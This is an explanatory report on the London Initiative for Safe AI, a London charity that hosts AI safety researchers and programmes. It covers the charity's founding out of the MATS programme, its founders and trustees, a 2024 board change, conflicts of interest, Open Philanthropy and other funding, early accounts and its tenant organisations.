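# The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA): its founders, directors, funders and members

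## What is LISA, and who founded it?

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a charity that runs a shared office and research hub in London for people who work on AI safety, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The office opened in September 2023. Small organisations have desks there as ongoing tenants, training programmes use the space for the length of a cohort, and individual researchers work there independently or for universities or companies based elsewhere. LISA is the working name of Safe AI London Ltd, a company limited by guarantee, which is a type of British company that has no shareholders and is common among charities.

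LISA's entry in the Charity Commission's register of charities, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, gives two purposes. The first is to advance education in AI safety by supporting and conducting research and contributing to public debate. The second is to protect public health and safety by helping to make sure that people develop, use and regulate AI safely. These purposes would allow LISA to do its own research, but it mostly provides space and support for other people's research. This makes it an example of field-building, which means adding people, organisations and shared facilities to a research field. Its largest known funder, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, similarly lists its grant page, *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025), under capacity building.

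Fox, Brozowski and colleagues (2024) described LISA's services in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, the post that introduced the office to the wider field. Residents had meals, meeting rooms, phone booths, desks they could use at any hour, and help with immigration, accommodation and operations. LISA also planned to offer fiscal sponsorship, in which an established body receives and administers grants for a project without its own legal entity. Affiliate members could attend talks and workshops; early speakers included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Long-term residents paid rates that depended on their circumstances.

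LISA's 2026 events calendar lists a fireside chat with the philosopher Will MacAskill and a talk by Tyler Tracy on automating research into AI control (ways of limiting the damage that an untrustworthy AI system can do). LISA also offers workstations, a weekly breakfast club, lunchtime talks and help from an in-house team to programmes that want to run a cohort in its office.

LISA chooses its occupants by their work, unlike an ordinary co-working space. In an early funding application on Manifund, a website where projects seek charitable grants, LISA said that its Research Director, its Operations Director and an advisory board of leaders of its member organisations would be responsible for admissions. They would consider an applicant's research competence, "cultural fit" and fit with LISA's mission. Individual residents would mostly need a record of good AI safety research or a convincing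 reference.

LISA changed its description of its role early on. In the copy of the announcement on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Fox and colleagues wrote of "incubating" researchers and small organisations. The version on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety discussion takes place, gives the more modest aim of accommodating "professional AI safety projects", a phrase repeated in a later LISA strategy document. The EA Forum text is marked as a copy of the LessWrong post, so the team presumably revised the LessWrong version afterwards.

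### MATS and its London operation

LISA grew out of the London operation of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, formerly SERI MATS), a research training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. The programme's main phase takes place in Berkeley, California. Selected participants then continue their research in an extension phase, which for years took place partly in London.

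For the MATS cohort that coincided with LISA's opening, 461 people applied and 69 entered a remote training phase in June, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*. Sixty went on to the research phase, which ran from 10 July to 1 September, and most of them worked in an office in Berkeley. Thirty-three then applied for the extension, and MATS accepted 25, based mainly on mentors' endorsements, a graded research plan and whether the applicant had secured outside funding.

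The extension began on 18 September 2023 and was to last until 1 January. Sixteen of the 25 spent it at LISA, two worked from an office in Berkeley and seven worked remotely. The programme expected them to turn their projects into publications, usually their first, with less guidance from their mentors than before. Those in London needed desks, colleagues and some organised support, and MATS did not run its main programme there.

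LISA supplied these. In a testimonial that LISA published, Henry Sleight wrote on behalf of "MATS 4.1", evidently the extension of this fourth cohort, that it "would not have been possible without LISA". Sleight also mentioned "the only MATS team member in London". MATS had previously had more people there. Mike Brozowski had managed business operations for its London programme, and Joe Murray had been an operations generalist for it. Both were on LISA's staff by early 2024. It seems likely that much of the London operation became LISA and that MATS went on to use the office as a hosted programme.

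### From incorporation to Holywell Row

LISA's company was formed on 19 June 2023, two weeks after the MATS summer cohort began its training. It later changed its name to Safe AI London Ltd. The Charity Commission's entry refers to a certificate of change of name dated 24 October 2023 but does not give the earlier name. LISA's office had opened in September, so it was already receiving researchers when the name changed.

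The public announcement came some months later. The post appears on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the EA Forum, under James Fox's name and dated 5 February 2024. Until then the office had relied on word of mouth. The company it belonged to became a registered charity on 14 January 2025, sixteen months after the office opened.

LISA's first premises were at Techspace, 38-40 Commercial Road, in east London. The company's registered office was also there until 27 March 2024, when it changed to 24 Old Bond Street, according to the filing summary in Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*. A registered office is only the address for official correspondence, and researchers need not work there. The working office moved to the Old Street area, which is a different place from Old Bond Street in the West End.

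LISA made that move between February 2024 and February 2025, but the exact date is uncertain. Replying to a comment on the announcement, Fox wrote for LISA that the office would probably move to Old Street or Shoreditch "in the coming months". The team wanted more room, and Fox pointed to the technology offices at King's Cross and the stations with trains to Oxford, Cambridge and the continent. LISA's advertisement for a chief executive, which had a closing date of 24 February 2025, gave the job's location as Old Street. LISA changed its registered office in March 2024, which is consistent with a move that spring but does not establish one. The charity register gives its address as 25 Holywell Row, near Old Street.

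### Who counts as a founder

Mike Brozowski, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith have the clearest claim to be called LISA's founders. The short biographies in the Manifund application say that Brozowski "co-founded LISA" and call Kidd and Smith co-founders. Fox's biography in the same document says that he "co-leads LISA" and oversees its research priorities and strategy, but does not mention founding it.

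The announcement credits more people. Fox and colleagues named a team of six and an advisory board of five, all of whom they said had "contributed significantly to the founding of LISA". The team consisted of the four leaders, plus Murray as Operations Lead and Nina Wolff-Ingham as Office Manager. The advisers led organisations or programmes that used the office.

These accounts are compatible. The application gives people's titles, so it can be read as LISA's own statement, in early 2024, of who its co-founders were. The announcement acknowledges help. An adviser who brought an organisation into a new and half-empty office contributed to LISA's founding, since a hub without tenants would have had little to offer, but that does not make them a co-founder in the usual sense. The announcement is therefore not evidence that LISA had eleven founders.

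The evidence supports calling Fox an early co-leader, but it does not establish that he was a founder. He posted the announcement, held one of the two senior staff posts and sat on the company's board. However, a company director is not necessarily a founder, and Endole's summary does not show whether Fox was on the board from the beginning. It records that Fox, Smith and Brozowski (listed there as Michal Brzozowski) all resigned as directors on 25 July 2024, while Kidd remained, but it does not say when the three were appointed.

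All of this comes from LISA itself or from its company filings. The biographies were also part of a funding request, so LISA had an incentive to present its founding team as strong. There is little reason to doubt them about who held which post, and the company record confirms that the four leaders were directors.

### The four leaders at the start

Brozowski and Fox ran LISA as staff, while Kidd and Smith were unpaid non-executive directors who also ran MATS. The details below are from the biographies in LISA's application.

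Brozowski, the Operations Director, had more than seven years' experience in senior operational roles, some of it at young, fast-growing companies. He led operations at several financial technology firms before he took on the business side of MATS in London. LISA grew out of that London operation, and he is the only one of the three co-founders whose biography says he worked there.

Fox, the Research Director, was writing up a computer science doctorate on technical AI safety at the University of Oxford. His work covered game theory, causality, reinforcement learning and agent foundations (the theory of what it means for a system to pursue goals). His supervisors were Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, and Michael Wooldridge and Alessandro Abate of Oxford. LISA planned to award research fellowships, and Fox was to meet the fellows every two weeks to criticise and guide their work.

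Kidd had a doctorate in physics from the University of Queensland, where he had also tutored and had run the effective altruism student group for three years. By the time of the application, he was Co-Director of MATS and a regrantor at Manifund, which means he recommended grants from a budget set aside for the purpose.

Smith, the other Co-Director of MATS, had studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford University and done research at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He had also organised educational programmes and worked in operations, including at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

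The Operations Director, the Operations Lead and both non-executive directors therefore came from MATS. Fox and Wolff-Ingham, whose background was in hospitality and events, are the only team members whose biographies don't mention earlier work for MATS.

### The case for London

Fox and colleagues began the founders' argument by describing London as the only place outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI laboratories had offices (they named Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta). London also had researchers and software engineers who wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture.

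The British government also made London attractive. It had hosted the first AI safety summit and set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Policy-makers and researchers were within half an hour of each other. Immigration rules were also part of the argument for London, because American rules kept some people out of California and British rules made it easier to bring in a cohort of trainees. But the team wrote that no other office in the city hosted only AI safety professionals.

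Lewis Hammond, Research Director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, made a similar case in a testimonial for LISA, also citing London's universities and its closeness to Oxford and Cambridge. Hammond argued that a young field especially needs places where its researchers can meet.

The team also argued that AI safety had no settled methods, so it needed people to try many lines of research. Laboratories, universities and governments were covering too few of these lines and had few posts. Strong researchers could finish MATS, or a relevant doctorate, and find no job in the field. Working alone made them less productive, and starting an organisation meant finding co-founders and dealing with legal and administrative work before any research could begin. A shared office with operational support was supposed to help researchers in this position.

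The MATS figures give this some support. Rocket and colleagues found that 75% of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field when the programme ended, and more than half of the cohort applied to continue. This is good evidence that scholars wanted more months of supported research, but it does not measure the shortage of posts. Kidd and Smith also co-wrote the retrospective, so it is not an independent check on their reasoning.

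The team also addressed the objection that AISI made LISA redundant. It replied that AISI concentrated on evaluating the most advanced models, while LISA would house more fundamental research. Another objection was that the best researchers would all find jobs in industry anyway. The team said that it would count such a job as a success, that good researchers also had attractive offers outside AI safety, and that industry did not support every worthwhile line of research. On this reasoning, the office is valuable partly because it keeps people in the field until they find a suitable job.

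Readers also commented on the copy that Fox and colleagues posted on the EA Forum. One thought the plan had too many stages for a fast-moving technology and that its last steps relied on a single route to success. Another, writing from a policy perspective, welcomed a common venue for meetings but wanted more room for legal and political researchers. Fox replied to this reader that there was no rigid split between technical and non-technical members.

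## Who has directed LISA, and who is responsible for it now?

LISA's staff run its office, but its trustees are legally responsible for the charity. The word "director" can obscure this difference because it is used for both roles. Brozowski and Fox had it in their job titles, but theirs were staff jobs that didn't require a seat on the board. Company directors are members of the board, and because LISA is a charitable company, they are also its charity trustees.

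The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, the list of trustees in LISA's register entry, describes trustees as the people who control a charity's "work, management and administration" on behalf of its beneficiaries. Trustees can delegate the daily work to staff but remain responsible for it. If LISA signed a lease it could not afford, the trustees would have to answer to the Commission, even if a staff member had negotiated it.

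### The first board and its advisers

Until July 2024 all four early leaders sat on the board: Brozowski and Fox, who were paid staff, and Kidd and Smith, who were unpaid and ran MATS. Endole's summary of the company's filings does not show whether anyone else served with them.

Founders of new companies often govern them in this way, but the arrangement had a weakness. A board is supposed to supervise senior staff, set their pay and replace them if necessary, and none of the four known directors was independent of both LISA's payroll and MATS, which used the office. When the board discussed Brozowski's or Fox's pay, only Kidd and Smith had no personal stake. When it discussed MATS, Kidd and Smith did have a stake, which left the decision to two employees, one of whom had previously worked for MATS. There is no evidence that this led to a bad decision.

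Fox and colleagues listed the five members of LISA's advisory board: Henry Sleight of the MATS extension, Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Jamie Bernardi of BlueDot Impact and Callum McDougall of ARENA, a training course in machine learning engineering. The board met LISA's team frequently, partly so that tenants could say what they needed from the office.

Their other task was to help Brozowski and Fox choose new tenants. LISA said in its Manifund application that the group would draw on the team's experience of selecting mentors and trainees for MATS and seek references from MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors or employers. LISA also planned to review residents' work regularly to check that the office was still the best place to support it.

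LISA had good reason to involve the tenants, because judging research in a young field takes expertise and Fox was the only member of its staff whose biography described a research background in AI safety. But the tenants also had an interest in who got the remaining desks. They might prefer research like their own, and some applicants would compete with them for grants and staff. Relying on MATS for both experience and references could narrow the intake further. LISA recognised the danger of groupthink and said it would support a wide range of research agendas, expecting some to fail.

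An advisory board has no legal powers of its own, so the company's directors remained responsible for admissions decisions, whatever part the five advisers played in them.

### The board change of July 2024

Brozowski, Fox and Smith left the board on 25 July 2024, while Kidd stayed. The company adopted new articles of association, the rules by which a company governs itself, on the same day.

The company did this by special resolution, which requires at least three-quarters of its members' votes. In a company limited by guarantee, the members are the people or bodies that promise to contribute a small sum if it closes with debts. LISA's member organisations are tenants, and renting desks does not by itself give them a vote on the company's articles.

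Adam Gleave had also joined the board by 30 September 2024, and Andrew Sutton by 1 November. Endole lists changes to their details as directors on those dates, so both may have joined earlier. The company then amended its new articles, and Companies House, the official register of companies, recorded the amendment on 10 January 2025. The Charity Commission registered LISA as a charity four days later.

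A company has several reasons under charity law to make changes like these before it registers as a charity. In England and Wales, a charity must have only charitable purposes and serve the public benefit, so its articles have to commit it to both. Its trustees must pursue those purposes, follow the articles, act in the charity's best interests, manage its money responsibly, and use reasonable care and skill.

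Trustees also generally serve without pay. A charity may not employ one of its trustees, or pay someone for being a trustee, unless its articles, the law, the Charity Commission or a court allows it. The Charities Act 2011 lets charities pay a minority of their trustees for certain other services, subject to conditions, but this does not cover employment contracts.

LISA probably changed its board to prepare for registration. Brozowski and Fox held staff jobs, and LISA would have needed specific authority to keep paying their salaries if they had stayed on the board, so it was simpler for them to leave. The timing also supports this explanation, since LISA adopted new articles on the same day and made the final amendment just before registration. The explanation is an inference, because neither the charity register nor Endole's summary gives a reason for the resignations.

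The rule on pay doesn't explain why Smith left either, since he was unpaid. His resignation left one MATS leader on the board instead of two, which would have made it easier for the board to make decisions about MATS independently. He may also have had his own reasons.

Registration placed LISA under the supervision of the Commission, to which it must now send regular returns and accounts. The Commission can open an inquiry into a charity and, in serious cases, remove a trustee. Registration had less effect on the daily running of the office. Brozowski and Fox left the board but kept their staff jobs, and they still made up LISA's leadership team when it began looking for a chief executive.

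### The search for a chief executive

LISA advertised for a chief executive on LessWrong in early 2025, with a closing date of 24 February. The copy on LISA's own pages gave 28 February, with applications reviewed as they arrived, so LISA seems to have extended the deadline. The salary was £95,000 to £125,000, or possibly more for an exceptional candidate. Applicants faced two rounds of interviews with a written work test in between.

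The chief executive would lead five full-time staff and report to the trustees. The duties included:

- setting LISA's direction and choosing between opportunities for growth
- raising money, and writing strategy documents and analyses of LISA's impact
- managing relations with funders, tenants and suppliers
- coordinating admissions to the office, with scope to develop new programmes
- managing risks to LISA's safety and finances.

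LISA wanted someone who had been a senior manager, a start-up founder or an executive. It called an interest in AI safety, especially in large-scale and catastrophic risks, "critical", but previous experience in the field only "desirable". Its description of an excellent candidate included substantial knowledge of AI safety, which a candidate might show by having published research or assessed grants. LISA also asked for some awareness of the law on charitable companies and for experience of running a space where people with different evidence-based views could debate.

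Someone replied under the LessWrong post that Brozowski and Fox were the leadership team and that "there has never been a LISA CEO". A reader objected that someone must have been running LISA, and asked why it now needed a boss.

The advertisement does not give a reason, but the board change suggests one. Brozowski and Fox knew the office best, and while they were company directors they took part in every board decision. Once they had left, the trustees were supervising two senior employees with separate areas of work, and neither was in charge of the whole organisation. A chief executive would give the trustees one person to instruct and hold to account. LISA also wanted to widen its donor base and perhaps start new programmes, which may have been reason enough.

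LISA also made the chief executive, a new post, responsible for coordinating admissions. The advertisement doesn't mention the advisory board, so it is unclear whether the board continued to advise.

The result of the search is unknown. The charity register, Endole's summary and the later biographies of Brozowski and Fox do not name a chief executive. The post may still be filled, because the register lists trustees, not staff, and a chief executive who is not on the board would not appear among the company's directors. These records therefore can't show who runs the office now.

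Brozowski and Fox have both left. Brozowski is now Operations Specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, according to its staff biography *Mike Brozowski*. Fox is a Senior Science Associate at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of scientific research, where he leads the AI Safety Science programme, according to its biography *James Fox*. Neither biography gives a starting date, but both men were still LISA's leadership team when it advertised for a chief executive, so they must have left in 2025 or later.

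The Future of Life Institute's biography credits Brozowski with "co-founding" LISA, as LISA's own application did. Schmidt Sciences describes Fox as LISA's former Research Director and does not call him a founder of LISA, though it says he has helped to found several AI start-ups.

### The trustees in 2026

The register listed six trustees in May 2026: Charles Ciumei KC (chair), Connor Campbell, Adam Gleave, Ryan Kidd, David Norman and Andrew Sutton. Campbell joined on 19 March 2026. The other five were already trustees in September 2025. The trustees are responsible for keeping the list up to date, so changes can take time to appear.

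Kidd is the only trustee who was also a founder of LISA. He lists his seat on its board on his website.

Gleave is almost certainly the co-founder and chief executive of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation based in California. FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) lists an Adam Gleave with those titles on the programme committee of a two-day research meeting in London that March. The trustee has the same uncommon name and a doctorate. Fox and colleagues listed FAR.AI's chief executive among LISA's first speakers, and in LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers* he described spending several days at the office and being impressed by its junior researchers. None of these sources mentions a seat on the board, so the identification is based on his name, field and connection with LISA.

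The KC in Ciumei's title stands for King's Counsel, a rank held mainly by senior barristers. Having a lawyer as chair could help a young charity that has recently rewritten its articles, but the register does not include his area of law or the board's reasons for choosing him.

The register gives Sutton's full name as Andrew Keith Sutton. He may well be the Andrew Sutton listed as an affiliate on *Team*, the staff page of GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI. That Andrew Sutton is a visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where he works on AI governance and the financial system, and he would be a plausible trustee for LISA. But the name is common, and GovAI's page gives no middle name and does not mention LISA, so this evidence is not enough to confirm that they are the same person.

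Norman's and Campbell's professional backgrounds are unknown. The register lists no occupation for either of them, and a professional profile under either name could count as evidence only if it stated a connection with LISA.

### Conflicts of interest

Kidd helps to lead MATS, whose extension has used LISA's office. This can create a conflict of interest, because he must act in LISA's best interests as a trustee while also serving the interests of MATS. The two organisations usually want the same thing, since LISA exists partly to house programmes like the MATS extension, but they can disagree about terms.

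Rent is the clearest example of the conflict. LISA's rates varied with residents' circumstances, so a fixed price list might not settle what a programme should pay. A lower rate would save MATS money but reduce LISA's income. The trustees might also have to choose between MATS and another programme that wanted the same desks in the same months. If MATS moved its London work elsewhere, the conflict would remain in a different form, because MATS and LISA could then compete for funding and staff.

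This is mainly a conflict of loyalty, in which a trustee owes a duty to another organisation. In a financial conflict, the trustee or someone close to them stands to gain. A trustee can have both, for instance if their salary comes from an organisation that is negotiating with the charity.

Kidd also advises Catalyze Impact and Pivotal Research. Including the MATS extension, he now leads or advises three of the six programmes that LISA's advertisement said it housed in early 2025. He is also a regrantor at Manifund, where LISA applied for money. If he considered recommending a grant to LISA, he would have a conflict of interest because he sits on its board, and Manifund would have to manage that conflict on its side.

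If the identification of Gleave is right, he also has a conflict of loyalty. Fox and colleagues described FAR.AI as a similar centre and said LISA hoped to strengthen its partnership with it. They also grouped FAR.AI's office, FAR Labs, with LISA as a place that supports new researchers and organisations. FAR.AI could therefore work with LISA on some projects and compete with it for grants or events.

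The law allows trustees to have connections like these but regulates how they handle them. Under the Companies Act 2006, a director must avoid situations in which personal interests or other duties conflict with the company's interests, unless the company has properly authorised the conflict. A director must also tell the other directors about any interest in a transaction the company is considering. In a charitable company, the other directors can authorise a conflict only if the articles allow it, and the vote of the director concerned does not count.

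The Charity Commission expects trustees to declare a conflict of interest as soon as they become aware of it. The board should then consider whether to remove the conflict, for example by choosing another supplier or tenant, or by asking the trustee to resign. If the board decides it can manage the conflict, the trustee would normally stay out of the discussion and the vote, and the minutes should record this.

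LISA's current board is large enough to work this way. Five trustees could decide on MATS's rent without Kidd, and four would remain if a decision also affected FAR.AI. The extra trouble may be worth accepting, because a charity in a small field may struggle to find trustees who understand the work and have no ties to anyone in it, and Kidd knows from experience what a training programme needs from an office.

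There is no evidence that Kidd or Gleave has put another organisation's interests ahead of LISA's. An outsider would need the board's minutes or register of interests to know how it has handled particular conflicts. The annual accounts may help, because accounting rules require charities to disclose certain transactions with trustees and with people or organisations connected to them.

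## Who pays for LISA, and what does the money buy?

LISA's income comes from grants and from fees occupants pay for space. Open Philanthropy has provided almost all of the known grant money, in four awards totalling about $3.44 million. The fees are harder to measure because Endole's summary of LISA's first accounts doesn't include a turnover figure.

### The Open Philanthropy grants

| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Programme |
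|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, probably November 2023 | £640,000 ($821,248) | London coworking space, over two years | Capacity building |
| Uncertain, probably before 2025 | $237,000 | General support | Risks from advanced AI |
| July 2024 | £563,600 ($739,105) | General support | Capacity building |
| March 2025 | £1,268,000 ($1,647,005) | General support | Capacity building |

These are four separate awards. Open Philanthropy lists the coworking, July 2024 and March 2025 grants individually. The $237,000 grant came from a different programme and has its own entry in the records of Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.

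The dates of the first two grants are less clear. Open Philanthropy said that its July 2024 award followed support in November 2023. That probably refers to the coworking grant, which came from the same programme as the July award. However, LISA wrote in early 2024 that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund its first six months. That description fits the smaller award better than a two-year grant, so both grants may date from around that time. Open Philanthropy's entry for the smaller award also describes LISA in the same words as in July 2024, whereas in March 2025 it called LISA a registered charity. This suggests that it made the smaller award before LISA registered in January 2025.

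LISA can spend general support on any of its charitable work, including rent and salaries. Open Philanthropy gave the coworking grant specifically for the office.

There is no sign that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has made LISA another grant since March 2025. It did not say how long the March 2025 grant was meant to last, so LISA may have spent it within a year or may still have some left.

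In October 2024 Open Philanthropy made a separate grant of £1,256,600 to Arcadia Impact, an organisation that supports effective altruism groups and AI safety projects in London. According to the *Arcadia Impact* entry on Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles grant records, the money was partly for an initiative called "Safe AI London". The grant is easy to mistake for one to LISA because LISA's company has almost the same name, Safe AI London Ltd.

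### Lightspeed Grants and other possible donors

LISA named Lightspeed Grants as the other funder of its first six months. Lightcone Infrastructure ran Lightspeed Grants, and the programme's main funder was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to the launch post, *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th*.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which recommends grants to Tallinn and other donors, published Lightspeed's awards together with its own. The list includes a company called MATS London Ltd, but not LISA under that name. The company received $282,300 from Lightspeed, in payments of $185,300 and $97,000. The money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity, probably because the company was not yet a charity.

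Lightspeed gave $282,300 to MATS London Ltd, which was probably the name of LISA's company before October 2023. The name fits LISA's origins in MATS, and Lightspeed lists the main MATS programme separately. The charity register does not give the company's old name, so the link is an inference.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not appear to have added to this. Its full list of grants, which runs to the 2026 round, includes $97,000 for MATS London Ltd, but that is the second Lightspeed payment. The list does not include LISA under its present name.

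LISA told potential donors in early 2024 that it was seeking money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund lists only successful applicants, and LISA is not among them, so it is unclear whether the fund rejected LISA or never received a full application. The fund does support similar organisations, such as the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which received at least $300,000 in the 2025 round and $474,000 in the 2026 round.

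There is also no evidence that LISA raised money on Manifund. Its page there is a funding request, and the text lists no donations.

### The early budget

In its Manifund application, LISA asked for at least twelve months of funding and offered donors three levels of spending:

- "Basic", at $1.22 million a year, would pay LISA's staff and run a minimal office with room for 120 researchers.
- "Core", at $2.28 million, would add subsidised space for individual researchers and new organisations.
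- "Core + Fellowships", at $3.74 million, would also fund ten research fellows at about $100,000 each.

LISA calculated that the Basic budget came to about $10,000 per researcher per year, assuming a full office of 120 researchers. With 60 researchers, the cost would be about $20,000 each, since most of the wages and running costs would stay the same. The Core budget would cost $19,000 per researcher with a full office.

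Ten fellowships at $100,000 each would cost $1 million, but the top level is $1.46 million more expensive than Core. The remaining $460,000 or so may cover other costs, such as administration or research expenses, but LISA offered a detailed budget only on request.

LISA received funding much closer to the Basic level than to the full plan. If it spent the coworking grant evenly over two years and the July 2024 grant over one year, the two grants together would have provided about £884,000 for that year, or $1.12 million at the exchange rate in LISA's application. This is slightly less than the Basic budget, although fees and the $237,000 grant could have made up the difference.

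The March 2025 grant was enough to cover Basic for a year, but not Core. All four Open Philanthropy grants and the probable Lightspeed grant total about $3.73 million, slightly less than LISA had hoped to spend in a single year.

The research fellowships probably never ran. LISA intended them for people who had already done promising AI safety research, for instance in MATS or during a doctorate, and would have required a progress report every three months. There is no record of LISA appointing any fellows, and the known grants could not have paid for ten of them as well as the office. LISA could still have funded one or two fellowships from its general support.

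### Who pays for a desk

LISA's funders cover at least part of the cost of a desk for occupants who can't afford the full rate. The Core budget shows that LISA most wanted to subsidise independent researchers and new organisations, who are the least likely to have an employer or a large grant to pay for an office. Established organisations and training programmes with their own funding presumably pay closer to the full cost, but LISA does not appear to publish its rates.

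The subsidy accounts for the $1.06 million difference between the Basic and Core budgets, which is almost as much as the whole Basic budget. This suggests that at the Basic level LISA expected occupants to pay for much of the space. LISA did not say how many desks it would subsidise or by how much.

Even with a free desk, someone who leaves a doctorate without a job would still need a salary or a personal grant to live on. The fellowships would have paid researchers as well as giving them desks. Without the fellowships, LISA could mainly help researchers who already had an income from elsewhere.

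### The first accounts

LISA's first accounts run from the formation of its company in June 2023 to 30 June 2024. Endole gives these figures from them:

| Item | 30 June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Total assets | £517,020 |
| Liabilities | £213,990 |
| Net assets | £303,040 |
| Cash in bank | £25,770 |
| Employees | 5 |

LISA's net assets, the stated value of everything it owned minus everything it owed, were about £303,000. That was a reasonable cushion for a young organisation, equal to nearly four months of spending at the Basic rate. Its cash alone would have lasted only about ten days at that rate. LISA's actual spending may have been lower, since it had planned the Basic budget for a larger office.

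Most of LISA's assets were therefore not cash. Endole's summary does not break down the assets or the liabilities. The non-cash assets could have included grant payments LISA was still owed, a deposit on its premises, prepaid rent or office equipment. The liabilities could have been ordinary bills, or money LISA had received for work it had not yet done.

The low cash balance is weak evidence that LISA was in trouble, because it covers a single day and Open Philanthropy awarded another £563,600 the following month. But it shows how much LISA's finances could depend on when a grant arrived. LISA had to pay wages and rent every month, so a delay of a few weeks could have been a problem even though its assets were much greater than its debts.

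LISA also had five full-time staff when it advertised for a chief executive in early 2025. The July 2024 grant therefore does not seem to have enlarged the permanent team, although it may have helped pay for the new premises.

LISA's next accounts, for the year to 30 June 2025, were due at Companies House by 31 March 2026. They should be more informative because they cover a full year of operation and the first months of the March 2025 grant. A mid-2026 copy of the Charity Commission's register gives no income or spending for LISA, possibly because the Commission still marked it as recently registered.

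### Relying on one funder

Open Philanthropy has provided about 92% of LISA's known grant money, if the Lightspeed grant was LISA's. Its share of LISA's total income must be lower, because occupants also pay fees. Still, if Open Philanthropy withdrew its support, LISA would probably have to shrink or close unless it quickly found another funder.

A single committed funder helps LISA, which has to sign leases and employ staff before it knows exactly who will need desks. LISA told donors that long-term stability was "incredibly important" to its members. General support also lets it move money between rent, staff and subsidies as its needs change. The March 2025 grant was more than twice the size of the one before, which suggests that Open Philanthropy was satisfied with LISA's work. But Open Philanthropy's public grant records don't include an evaluation, so outsiders can't check the basis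 for that judgment.

The risk extends beyond LISA's own grants, because Open Philanthropy also funds some of the work done in the office. In January 2025 it awarded £845,790 to ARENA, one of LISA's early tenants, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. If ARENA pays for its space out of that grant, some of LISA's fee income comes from Open Philanthropy too. A change in the funder's priorities could then reduce both LISA's grants and its tenants' ability to pay.

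Reliance on one grantmaker could also affect which research LISA supports. LISA wanted a wide range of research agendas, which is harder to maintain if the office and many of its occupants depend on the same grantmaker's judgment. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy has told LISA whom to admit, but its effect could be indirect, since researchers it declines to fund may be unable to afford to work in London.

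LISA said in early 2024 that it welcomed money from several sources, and a year later it made widening its donor base one of the new chief executive's tasks. However, the obvious alternatives to Open Philanthropy have some ties to it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round distributed money from Tallinn and from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Good Ventures.

Higher fees would also make LISA less dependent on grants, but they would work against its reason for subsidising desks, because independent researchers might have to leave. LISA could charge well-funded organisations enough to support the independent researchers, if those organisations still preferred its office to an ordinary commercial one.

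## Who works at LISA, and what has it added to AI safety in Britain?

Apollo Research, ARENA, LASR Labs and Pivotal still appear to be at LISA, or in the same building, in late 2026. BlueDot Impact has moved most of its staff to California, and MATS now has its own London office.

The most recent list of LISA's occupants comes from a 2026 LASR Labs advertisement for a course there starting in January 2027. It names Apollo, ARENA, Pivotal, IAPS, which works on AI policy, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. LASR gave these only as examples, so an organisation missing from the list may still be at LISA. IAPS and Tarbell may have desks there as organisations, or just a few staff who work there.

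| Occupant | What it does | First recorded at LISA | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member organisations** | | | |
| Apollo Research | Tests AI systems for deceptive and other dangerous behaviour | 2023 | In the same building |
| BlueDot Impact | Runs courses on AI safety | 2023 | Most staff have left |
| Leap Labs | Studies how AI models work internally | 2023 | Unknown; no dated record after early 2024 |
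| **Hosted programmes** | | | |
| ARENA | Five-week course in machine learning engineering | Early 2024 | Latest known course ended in June 2026 |
| LASR Labs | 13-week programme in which small teams write a paper | Early 2024 | Next course starts on 11 January 2027 |
| MATS extension | Further research by selected MATS participants | September 2023 | MATS has its own office |
| Pivotal | Nine-week research fellowship | Early 2025 | On LASR's list |
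| PIBBSS | Fellowship for researchers from other disciplines | Early 2024 | Unknown; no record after early 2025 |
| Catalyze Impact | Helps people start AI safety organisations | Early 2025 | Unknown; no later record |

LISA also has many individual occupants. In early 2025 LISA counted researchers from more than 50 other organisations and universities.

### Departures and growth

BlueDot Impact wrote in *BlueDot Leaving Party*, the invitation to its farewell event at LISA, that most of its staff were going to San Francisco to build a new office. The invitation is undated, but BlueDot probably left between spring and autumn 2026. LASR Labs still named BlueDot as a neighbour in its advertisement for a course with a deadline of 30 March, but not in its next advertisement.

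BlueDot was doing well when it left. It had raised $25 million in 2025 and trained more than 6,000 people since 2022, according to its job advertisement, *Head of Operations*. LISA had aimed to help small organisations mature, and BlueDot did, but California now gets part of the benefit.

MATS has also grown. Its extension had 25 participants in autumn 2023. MATS's *Program Manager* (2026), a job advertisement, puts recent extension cohorts at 70 to 80 participants, who work in London, Berkeley or remotely. The London staff work from an office in Central Street, according to MATS's *Community Manager (London)* (2026). MATS also ran its main programme in both cities this autumn, according to *Autumn 2026*, its page for applicants.

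MATS has probably moved most or all of its London work out of LISA, although it also offers staff access to unnamed "partnered office spaces", which could include LISA.

Apollo Research's London office shares a building with LISA's offices, according to *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, an undated Apollo job advertisement, so Apollo may rent its own space there rather than being an ordinary LISA tenant. By the time of *Apollo Update May 2026*, it was hiring in San Francisco as well as London.

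### How a shared office is meant to help

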